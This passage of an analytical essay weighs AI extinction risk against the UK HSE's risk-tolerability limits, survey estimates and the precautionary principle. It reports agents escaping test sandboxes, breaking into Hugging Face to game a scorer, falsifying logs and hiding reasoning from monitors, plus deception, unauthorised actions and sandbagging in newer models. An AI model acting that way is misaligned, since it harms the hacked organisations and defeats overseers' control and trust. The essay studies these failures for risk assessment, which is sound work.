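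Kent considered several objections. One was that he ignored the experiment's benefits. He accepted that some forms of cost-benefit analysis might justify a looser limit, but said physicists would then have to tell the public that the benefits were worth the risk, whereas they had called the risk negligible. Another was that such strict limits would stop many ordinary activities. Kent thought people should take this objection seriously only if someone could name the activities.

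He was less sympathetic to the "asteroid test", which some people involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN, the European physics laboratory, had discussed. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might well cause human extinction. This puts the natural risk at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year, the same range as Russell's limit. The test would allow any artificial risk below about 1 in a billion.

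Kent replied that almost everyone alive will die of natural causes within 120 years, and that this does not excuse an industry that kills 10,000 people a year. People can also reduce the risk from asteroids, so nobody has to accept the natural level of risk. His objection undermines Russell's comparison with asteroids but not the one with nuclear power.

Kent also describes a much looser limit from the Second World War. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the first bomb test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above 3 in a million. Kent could find no calculation that would produce this figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at the time, suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made it up. If the report is accurate, Compton thought a 3 in a million chance of killing everyone was just about worth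 taking to win the war. With today's population, a risk of that size amounts to 24,000 expected deaths.

### Counting the people who would never live

These limits are based only on people alive now. Kent also made a rough estimate that includes future lives. If 10 billion people are alive at any time, each lives for 100 years, and humanity survives for another billion years, there will be 10¹⁷ future lives. That is about 10 million times the present population, so his limit falls from 1 in 10¹⁵ to 1 in 10²² a year.

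He acknowledged that this step is controversial, because it is unclear who bears the loss if future people never exist. He suggested readers ask themselves whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone. Those who say no have no reason to accept the stricter limit.

*Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction* (Tonn, 2009) estimates the acceptable risk from each of three obligations that people alive now have to later generations: the Fairness Criterion, the Unfinished Business Criterion and the Maintaining Options Criterion. All three estimates are 1 in 10²⁰ or lower. This approach may appeal to people who dislike adding up possible lives, since someone can have a duty to keep options open for later generations without knowing how many people they will include.

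Obligations to a very long future require a low yearly risk, but not necessarily one as low as Tonn's figure. For humanity to have a 99% chance of surviving another billion years, the yearly risk has to average about 1 in 100 billion. If Tonn's figure is yearly, it would keep the total risk over a billion years to about 1 in 100 billion. Anyone who adopts it must therefore believe that we owe future generations a near certainty of existing, not just a very good chance.

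In a later paper, *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, Tonn and Stiefel (2014) consider what should happen when a risk exceeds the acceptable level. They describe the risk over 1,000 years with a lower and an upper probability, and link different views of our obligations to actions that society might take. How useful such a range is depends on the limit chosen. If experts put the yearly risk from some technology between 1 in a trillion and 1 in 1,000, they would know very little about the risk, but even their lower figure would be 100 million times a limit of 1 in 10²⁰.

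### How far apart the limits are

The table lists the limits from most lenient to strictest. The last column gives the average number of deaths for a risk exactly at the limit, assuming a population of 8 billion.

| Limit | Probability per year | Probability per century | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's individual limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 800,000 a year |
| HSE's advice on new housing | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 80,000 a year |
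| Compton's reported wartime limit | One-off risk | 3 in a million in total | 24,000 in total |
| Russell, lenient end | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million | 80 a year |
| Russell, strict end, and the asteroid test | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | 8 a year |
| Kent's test for a negligible risk | One-off risk | 1.6 in 10 billion in total | About 1 in total |
| HSE's circular, expected deaths | 1 in 107 billion | 1 in 1.1 billion | 1 every 13 years |
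| HSE's point, slope of −1 | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 8 billion | 1 every 100 years |
| Kent, people alive now | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10¹³ | 1 every 125,000 years |
| HSE's point, slope of −1.5 | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10¹⁴ | 1 every 1.3 million years |
| Tonn, read as a yearly limit | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 every 12.5 billion years |
| HSE's point, slope of −2 | 1 in 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 1 in 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1 every 16 billion years |
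| Kent, with future lives | 1 in 10²² | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 every 1.25 trillion years |

If AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, the risk exceeds all of these limits, so there is no need to choose between them. The choice matters for someone who puts the risk at 1 in a million a year, because that is 100 times below HSE's individual limit but 100 times above the lenient end of Russell's range and about 800,000 times above the limit from a slope of −1.

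The strictest limits are also hard to apply, because no test of an AI system could show that its chance of causing extinction is below 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. Only a very well-established theory could do that, as physics arguably did for RHIC. Such a limit would therefore ban any system with a credible route to extinction until someone had a theory good enough to rule that route out. Kent accepted this for physics, and wrote that scientists might have to abandon an experiment, perhaps only temporarily, if they could not establish a tight enough bound on the risk. He also wanted society to agree on acceptable limits well before anyone proposed a dangerous experiment, and wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to check whether it met them.

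## Whether estimates of AI extinction risk exceed that probability

HSE's limits are yearly, but people who estimate the risk from AI usually give a total for a decade, a century or all of the future. If the total over T years is p, and the risk is the same every year, the yearly probability h is

h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T)

Over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, a 10% chance of extinction averages about 1.4 in 1,000 a year, a 1% chance about 1.4 in 10,000, and a 0.4% chance about 5 in 100,000. HSE's individual limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, is equivalent to about 0.74% by 2100, so raising an estimate from 0.5% to 1% moves it from below the limit to above it.

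The stricter limits are far lower: about 1 in 1.4 million by 2100 at the lenient end of Russell's range, and about 1 in 11 billion for an FN line with a slope of −1 through HSE's point. Someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction could still estimate a probability above both.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake.

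The main extinction question was how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When 1,321 researchers answered the same question in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

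Each respondent gets one of three versions of the question at random. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, one of the other two covers only disasters that result from people's inability to control advanced AI, and the third covers only the next 100 years. Across all three versions in 2024, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

If the median of 10% is a total to 2100, it averages 14 times HSE's individual limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. But the main question has no end date. Spread over 1,000 years, 10% is about 1 in 10,000 a year, which equals the limit. Most respondents probably have a shorter period in mind. They put even odds on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and in 2023 the version of the question about the next 100 years also had a median of at least 5%. Over a century, 5% is about 5 in 10,000 a year.

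A respondent's 10% may also include outcomes in which some people survive, because Grace worded the question broadly to cover anything that is effectively the end of humanity. She sees some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small fraction of the answers. But if the total probability of all these outcomes is 10% by 2100, the risk of extinction exceeds HSE's individual limit once it makes up more than about 7% of that total.

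*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers, overlooks this distinction. It says that many experts see around a 10% chance of extinction, and cites AI Impacts' survey among its sources. Its main argument is that society already demands strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would cause millions of times fewer deaths, so a somewhat lower estimate would change little.

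Some of the people who give these estimates do not regard the risk as intolerable. When AI Impacts asked respondents which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. About half of respondents gave an estimate of at least 10%, so some of that half evidently did not want AI to slow down.

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, professional forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. That is about 4 in 10,000 a year. The estimate is now mostly of historical interest because it predates the release of ChatGPT.

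In late spring 2026, the institute instead asked about the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, calls the institute's polling the best attempt so far. The article's own answer to whether AI will kill everyone is "probably not", though it finds the odds worryingly high. Any event that kills everyone also kills at least 10%, so an answer to the institute's question is an upper limit on the probability of extinction, which could be far lower.

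*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses an even wider definition of catastrophe, which can be met by a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks for the paper and gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. IDM notes that many risk frameworks would call such a probability "intolerable", and that this would normally trigger mandatory mitigation. HSE uses the word in a stronger sense, and a $100 billion loss would not put AI in its top region on the grounds discussed here.

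### What people inside the companies say

Some of the highest estimates come from people who work on AI safety. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work, agreed and put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10% (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026).

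*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% but did not specify a time period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He also said nobody knows how to estimate the chance.

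Many other well-known estimates are for "p(doom)", which has no agreed meaning. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people use it to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Dario Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is for a catastrophic outcome. Elon Musk has said around 20%, and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy 99.99%. The AI scientist Yann LeCun, who now runs AMI Labs, says only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

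The researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. He gave no number in this warning and did not say that everyone would die. None of these wider statements can be compared directly with a limit on deaths.

The table converts the estimates that have a period, or for which one is easy to assume.

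| Estimate | Outcome | Total | Average per year | Multiple of HSE's individual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams, without regulation or a slowdown | Extinction | 70% in 3 years | 33% | 3,300 |
| Hubinger | Extinction | Over 10% in 10 years | Over 1% | Over 100 |
| Median researcher in 2024, if the total is to 2100 | Extinction or disempowerment | 10% in 74 years | 0.14% | 14 |
| Forecasting tournament of 2022 | Extinction | 3% by 2100 | 0.04% | 4 |
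| For comparison | Extinction | 1% in 74 years | 0.014% | 1.4 |
| For comparison | Extinction | 0.4% in 74 years | 0.005% | 0.5 |

Williams's condition matters because an ordinary forecast allows for the possibility that governments will act in time. The forecast may be low partly because the forecaster expects strict regulation. If a regulator cites it as a reason to do nothing, it removes one of the things that made the forecast low. A regulator deciding whether to ban something needs to know how large the risk would be without a ban.

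### When the danger falls in a few years

An average yearly rate can be misleading if most of the danger falls within a few years. Suppose that the chance of extinction by 2100 is 0.4%, but all of it falls in the five years after someone first builds superintelligence. The average over 74 years is about half of HSE's individual limit, but the risk during those five years is about 8 in 10,000 a year, eight times the limit.

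If all the risk fell in a single year, a total risk of 0.01% would reach the limit, and a total of 10% would be 1,000 times the limit.

The annual risk from AI depends on which years are counted, unlike the risk from a chemical works, which is roughly the same from one year to the next. Someone who wants a low figure can average over a longer period, and a regulator who looks only at the present year may find almost no risk just before the dangerous period begins. It is fairer to apply the limit to the worst foreseeable year, but this requires estimates of when the danger will come and how large it is, and forecasters disagree about both.

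### How much the numbers can bear

There is no accident record for human extinction, so these probabilities express how strongly people believe it will happen. Such beliefs can be reasonable, but these are easy to shift.

The Forecasting Research Institute told one group of respondents about some unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to estimate the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts notes that their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

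If a forecast of 5% by 2100 fell by a factor of a million, it would be about 1 in 1.5 billion a year. That is below HSE's individual limit and even below the strict end of Russell's range, though still about 500 times above the FN line with a slope of −1. Whether AI exceeds most of the limits seriously proposed could therefore depend on the format of the answer.

Grace doubts that the effect explains her results. People who have thought a lot about the subject give about the same numbers as those who have not, or slightly higher ones, and she knows of only one experiment that found such a large drop. She also points out that someone who really means 0.0001%, and feels obliged to type a whole number, would type 0 or 1 rather than 5. This is a good defence of the median, but it helps less with the boundary, because HSE's individual limit is equivalent to 0.74% by 2100, which is between 0% and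 1%. Answers in round figures cannot show which side of that limit the least worried respondents are on.

Some of the answers are also inconsistent. In 2023, the median was 5% for the main question but 10% for one of the two narrower versions, although a narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one that contains it. Different people answered each version, and many presumably rounded to 5 or 10. Forecasts of AI's progress vary even more with the wording. In the 2024 survey, the forecast year for a 50% chance was 2042 when the question was about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when it was about the automation of every occupation. The equivalent gap in the previous survey was about 69 years, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites as a limitation of expert surveys in general.

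Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says many of them come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Grace replies to such criticism that the invitation does not mention risk, and that half of the respondents consider everyday harms such as misinformation before seeing any mention of extinction. The 2023 median was still 5% among people who had hardly thought about the social effects of very capable machines.

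However, selection can greatly affect the results. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the mean answer was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend, and the question was slightly different, so the result shows little about researchers. But people who resign in protest, or who reply to them online, are also a selected sample, though they may know things that outsiders do not. AI Impacts' survey probably includes too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at academic conferences.

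*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the survey's main question. These models were trained on human writing, which includes the surveys, so their agreement is hardly independent evidence.

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) reviewed 67 numerical claims about threats to humanity, including AI. It found that researchers often cite figures from poor applications of a method even when sounder estimates exist. One way to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened is to split it into steps and multiply their probabilities, but small disagreements about each step compound. If extinction requires five steps and each has a 60% chance, given the ones before it, the probability of extinction is about 8%. If each has a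 30% chance, it is about 0.24%. Two people with these estimates differ by only a factor of two at each step but are on opposite sides of HSE's individual limit.

New evidence may not resolve the disagreement between experts. Beard and colleagues warn that where evidence is sparse, a person's starting belief matters disproportionately. Suppose one expert starts at 10% and another at 0.01%, and both learn something that is five times as likely if AI will eventually cause extinction as if it won't. Under the standard rule for updating beliefs, the first moves to about 36% and the second to 0.05%. They still disagree about whether the risk exceeds the boundary, even though both reasoned correctly from the same evidence.

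Beard and colleagues still support making estimates, because they think governments need numbers to set priorities among threats. They recommend structured methods such as Delphi, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. The 272 experts did this in 2025, but the catastrophes they were asked about were far smaller than extinction. AI Impacts asked a question much closer to extinction, but its respondents answered only once and on their own.

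The existing estimates are therefore too weak to prove that the risk from AI exceeds the individual limit, and far too scattered to show that it falls below it. Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and suggests responding with urgent, more dedicated analysis instead of acting on the exact figures.

### What HSE does without a reliable estimate

In *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE distinguishes uncertainty, where people know what could go wrong but not how likely it is, from ignorance, where they have not thought of everything that could go wrong. AI involves both. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a known route to extinction leaves out every route that nobody has imagined, so even a careful estimate may be too low.

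HSE's hardest cases are those where nobody can test rival models of a hazard. It then relies on expert judgement, and says that confidence in that judgement depends on how the experts were chosen and their biases handled. By this standard, AI Impacts' survey deserves more weight than any individual's figure, because AI Impacts invites authors from a fixed list of publications and doesn't reveal the topic until they open the survey. But HSE also wants peer review and openness to other hypotheses, and a survey that records only a number from each expert does little to test the reasons for that number.

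HSE sets two conditions for invoking the precautionary principle. The first is a good reason to believe that serious harm might occur. A person can provide one by showing that the activity resembles others known to be dangerous, or by offering a sound theory of how the harm would happen, tested by peer review if necessary. The second is uncertainty so great that nobody can evaluate the possible outcomes with enough confidence to continue an ordinary risk assessment.

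Disagreement among experts seriously weakens the case for a ban if that case depends on proving that the risk exceeds 1 in 10,000 a year, but under the precautionary principle it is strong evidence that AI meets the second condition. Showing that AI meets the first condition still requires an argument about how it could kill everyone, and a large number of worried researchers can't replace that argument.

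Once both conditions hold, HSE works from credible scenarios, which range from the most likely worst case to the worst case possible, depending on the uncertainty. For AI, a regulator might assume that a system much more capable than humans would pursue an aim nobody intended, and ask which controls would still prevent a disaster. The regulator would not need to decide whether the chance of such a system going wrong was 1% or 30%.

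HSE sometimes assesses even ordinary risks without estimating probabilities. In 1993 it assessed the danger of a crush at Pinner Fair, a London street fair that draws about 50,000 people. HSE staff watched the fair, compared it with codes of practice and ranked the risks on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high" to decide which improvements to make first. HSE returned the next year and found that safety had improved significantly. A regulator could judge AI developers in a similar way, but it could not correct its mistakes after an extinction.

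A ban does not follow automatically from this. The United Nations definition that HSE quotes leaves room for weighing costs, because it rules out using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone only "cost effective measures". The UK government says in its principles for managing public risks that it will take precautions where irreversible harm may occur and nobody can assess the risk with confidence. It also says it will revisit such decisions as knowledge changes, which suits a temporary prohibition better than a permanent one.

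### Who has to prove what

In Britain, a government department that wants to rely on the precautionary principle has to justify doing so. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which examines the evidence behind proposed regulations, expects a department that cites irreversible harm to show, for instance, that returning to the earlier state would be impossible or very expensive, according to its *short guidance note precautionary principle*. Irreversibility is easy to show for extinction, so the department would mainly have to show that AI could plausibly cause it.

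After that, the burden of proof moves to the developer, because HSE makes those who create a risk responsible for controlling it. A supporter of the ban would require the developer to stop unless it can show that the risk is below the upper boundary, or at least that there are good grounds to trust the controls.

ALARP also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which must show that the cost of any safeguard it refuses is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. That calculation depends on how much the safeguard reduces the probability of extinction, which is as uncertain as the estimates behind the argument for a ban. If estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a million, so does the most that a developer must spend to remove a tenth of it. Unreliable estimates are therefore no reason to prefer ALARP over a ban.

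Critics bear the heaviest burden of proof under a third view, in which the benefits of AI count from the start and anyone who wants to forgo them has to prove that the danger is large enough. Current evidence is not enough to prove this to someone who starts from a very low estimate. Which view is right depends on whether a company has to justify exposing other people to a risk or they have to justify stopping it. HSE's framework starts from the position that the company has to justify the exposure.

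A developer might try to meet its burden by rating the risk from its current model as low, and that rating may well be correct. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, as Axios notes. They would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight and resisting attempts to shut them down. This assessment of what present systems can do deserves more weight than the fact that none of them has caused a disaster.

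But the researchers who give 10% are estimating the risk from all future advances in AI, so most of them could accept the rating without changing their estimate. A developer could honestly rate model after model as low risk until it built one that was not. Each rating would apply only to a system whose abilities the developer had measured. To extend it to the next system, the developer would need good reason to expect its controls to still work on a model that may be better at getting around them.

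## Whether the risk can be controlled and whether the public accepts it

HSE can put an activity in the top region without a numerical estimate of its risk if the risk is high and nobody can be confident in the controls, or if nothing will allay society's concerns. Evidence on both points has grown considerably since 2025. During 2026, four leading AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, and pollsters repeatedly asked Americans how fast AI should develop.

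### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious known case began as a safety test. In July 2026, to decide which safeguards several models needed, OpenAI was measuring how well they could attack software. The models ran as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own using software tools. Each agent had an isolated virtual computer and should have had no contact with the internet or other agents.

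According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found flaws in a piece of shared software and used them to leave each other messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran commands on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. About a week later, they had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

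Two staff members of METR, a research group that tests AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents using the message board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. A few agents refused to take part.

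The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, agents had found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they got them. Wijk and colleagues think the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

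This evidence makes one step in the usual argument for extinction risk more credible, because capable systems pursued an aim nobody intended, cooperated to achieve it, and mostly kept going after noting that it was wrong. That helps a supporter of a ban meet HSE's first condition for invoking the precautionary principle, that there is good reason to believe serious harm might occur. The evidence does not show that the agents could have killed everyone or that they were trying to hurt anyone.

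HSE asks for measures that work in practice, and whether they work depends on the people operating them. One team at OpenAI noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people in charge of the response did not know about the message board. They repaired the software and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had got out again. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert that led to the source of the intrusion. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

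The other companies' cases were smaller. The Californian broadcaster KTVU lists them in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google said that Gemini had got into three companies in May, in two cases with passwords and other credentials it found in a public repository. Meta blamed a misconfigured test for a breach by its Muse model. Failures at several companies suggest that the whole industry, rather than one careless company, was bad at containing the models it had in 2026.

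On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Most industries learn to control a hazard by correcting the causes of accidents. This works only if the early accidents are small and somebody notices them.

### Signs that controls are improving

OpenAI's main defence is that the July tests ran without many of the safeguards that it applies to its public products. It later built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. OpenAI also uses monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

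These results are encouraging, but OpenAI produced them itself, after the event. It had also used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the same incident may be an easy test for them. And a 100-fold reduction may still be too small. Applied to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, it would leave seven, and a single agent set up the message board. (The real number might be lower than seven, because the agents encouraged each other.)

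Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have checked whether its fixes address the causes of the Hugging Face incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the METR and Redwood researchers to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, so their review did not cover its planned fixes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigations of such incidents, which would examine, among other things, whether a developer's countermeasures would reliably address the root causes.

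A better test of the new controls came on 20 September, when an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes. This is real progress in detection since earlier in the year, when 54 days passed between an agent's first unintended access to the internet and the alert that exposed the incident.

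It is less impressive as containment, because an agent had again reached the internet when it should have been offline. OpenAI also took about two and a half hours after the alert to stop the run. In August, it had said that for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. Either this alert did not count as one of the most severe, or the procedure did not work as intended. A delay of a few hours did no great harm here, but it could with a system able to copy itself to other computers.

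The monitors also depend on models writing down what they are planning. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and that about 7% of the records contained small falsifications. But the agents did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning, and in the cases the investigators saw, they were trying to fool the scorer rather than people. The monitors' good results are therefore weak evidence that they would catch a system that deliberately hides its plans from the people watching it.

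### The model that OpenAI withheld

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of what it found in its own tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deception than its predecessor, did not accurately report what it had done in some tests, and tended to go beyond what the user had authorised without asking. Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

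The tests found a dangerous fault before release, and the company gave up a planned product because of it. This counts in favour of the controls, and it is what HSE would want from the operator of a hazardous plant.

But the fault itself counts against them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was better at complex tasks but worse at staying within its limits, and that OpenAI still had to find out why. Jain described a conflict between two aims of training. Users want an agent that persists when a task gets difficult, but such an agent may keep going where it has no permission. The same persistence had driven the July attack. Mint adds that the UK's AI Security Institute had found the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, more likely than two older ones to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. These findings show that a developer can't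 assume its next model will be as well behaved as its last, though two models from one company are not enough to establish a trend.

Withholding a model also protects people only from the risks of public use. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release.

### What tests and safety frameworks leave out

Häggström anticipated this problem in 2025. Developers say they test their models before deployment, but testers have to run a model to test it, so the company has already deployed it to its own staff. He was thinking of a model that might manipulate its testers. The harm in July 2026 also came from a test, though not through manipulation of the testers.

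Häggström also argues that no finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and notes that people kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. Models may also hide their abilities during tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In its 2025 safety framework, he notes, OpenAI listed sandbagging among the abilities it was not yet testing for. He concludes that testing is circular, because the results are reliable only if the model is not deceiving the testers, which is one of the things the tests are supposed to establish.

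Häggström goes too far in calling the procedure useless, since tests did find deception in GPT-6.1 Astra, and finding a fault is informative even if finding none is not. But HSE's question is whether anyone can be confident in the controls, and for that developers need a test that finds no fault to be informative too. Häggström thinks past models caused no disaster mainly because they were not capable enough to seriously challenge the tests.

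*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer of MIRI, makes a broader criticism of the safety frameworks in which companies set out how they will handle dangerous models. MIRI is a research group that wants an international halt to superintelligence, but the paper gives the three writers' own views. They examined the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and concentrated on those of Anthropic and DeepMind, which they consider stronger.

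Collman and colleagues compare developing advanced AI to crossing a minefield. A sensible plan would avoid the mines people can detect, improve the detectors, and allow for mines that nobody can detect yet. They find that most frameworks attempt the first, some the second, and almost none the third. In 2025, for example, Anthropic left persuasion out of its commitments because nobody understood it well enough, but promised to make a compelling case that no threat it left out carried a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues reply that poor understanding of a threat does not show that the threat is small. The software flaws that let the July agents escape are an example of undetected mines, because nobody at OpenAI knew about them.

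Collman and colleagues want each developer to estimate the chance that it will fail to anticipate a dangerous ability, fail to detect it, or fail to control it, and to state how much risk remains. If each failure had a hypothetical, independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 14%. None of the five frameworks contained such an estimate or a way to produce one.

This criticism has limits. The frameworks it covers date from December 2023 to March 2025, and OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025. The criticism is also based mainly on what companies have written, not on how well their safeguards work, and a company with a poor document might still have good controls. Nor does a framework necessarily need to give a probability, since HSE sometimes assesses hazards without one. But HSE expects whoever creates a serious risk to show that the controls are adequate, and a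 framework that considers only known dangers can't show that for a system whose abilities nobody can predict.

### Whether anyone is confident

People inside Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about whether control is possible. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said researchers had not found technical solutions for controlling the most advanced unreleased models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

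Her sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. If true, this undermines OpenAI's most promising safeguard. The sources are anonymous and outsiders cannot check their claim, so it deserves less weight than the METR and Redwood findings. The claim also concerns models that, according to Mills, do not yet far surpass humans in most fields.

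An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that a model can be dangerous even if the company never releases it, and that Anthropic was prepared to delay its work despite the expense. Anthropic had already halted some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, after its agents took unauthorised actions on the internet (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would also delay the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January.

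Amodei is more optimistic than the most worried employees. He wrote that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", although never zero (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). KTVU quotes him as saying that a pause in AI development would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He believes AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise.

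That is a claim about what people can achieve, whereas HSE asks about measures that someone could use. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei's reason for the delay was that Anthropic had decided its next model required better security and alignment than the company had at the time. Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, was moving more than 100 other employees, and had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. These steps should make the next model safer, but by Anthropic's own standard, its controls in November were not good enough for that model, let alone for a superintelligence.

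Amodei also wants a law requiring companies to assess the risks of each new model before they train it, as well as before they release it. This would suit HSE, which expects operators of severe hazards to explain their controls in advance, and it would answer Häggström's objection that testing comes too late. However, companies would have to predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Such a limit could work even if nobody knew how to control a superintelligence, because nobody would build one, but it would be a partial ban rather than an alternative to a ban.

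Under HSE's framework, lack of control is not a ground for judging the risk from today's models intolerable. These models have caused serious incidents, and OpenAI says their abilities make a loss of control possible. But the companies regained control each time, and the damage was nowhere near extinction.

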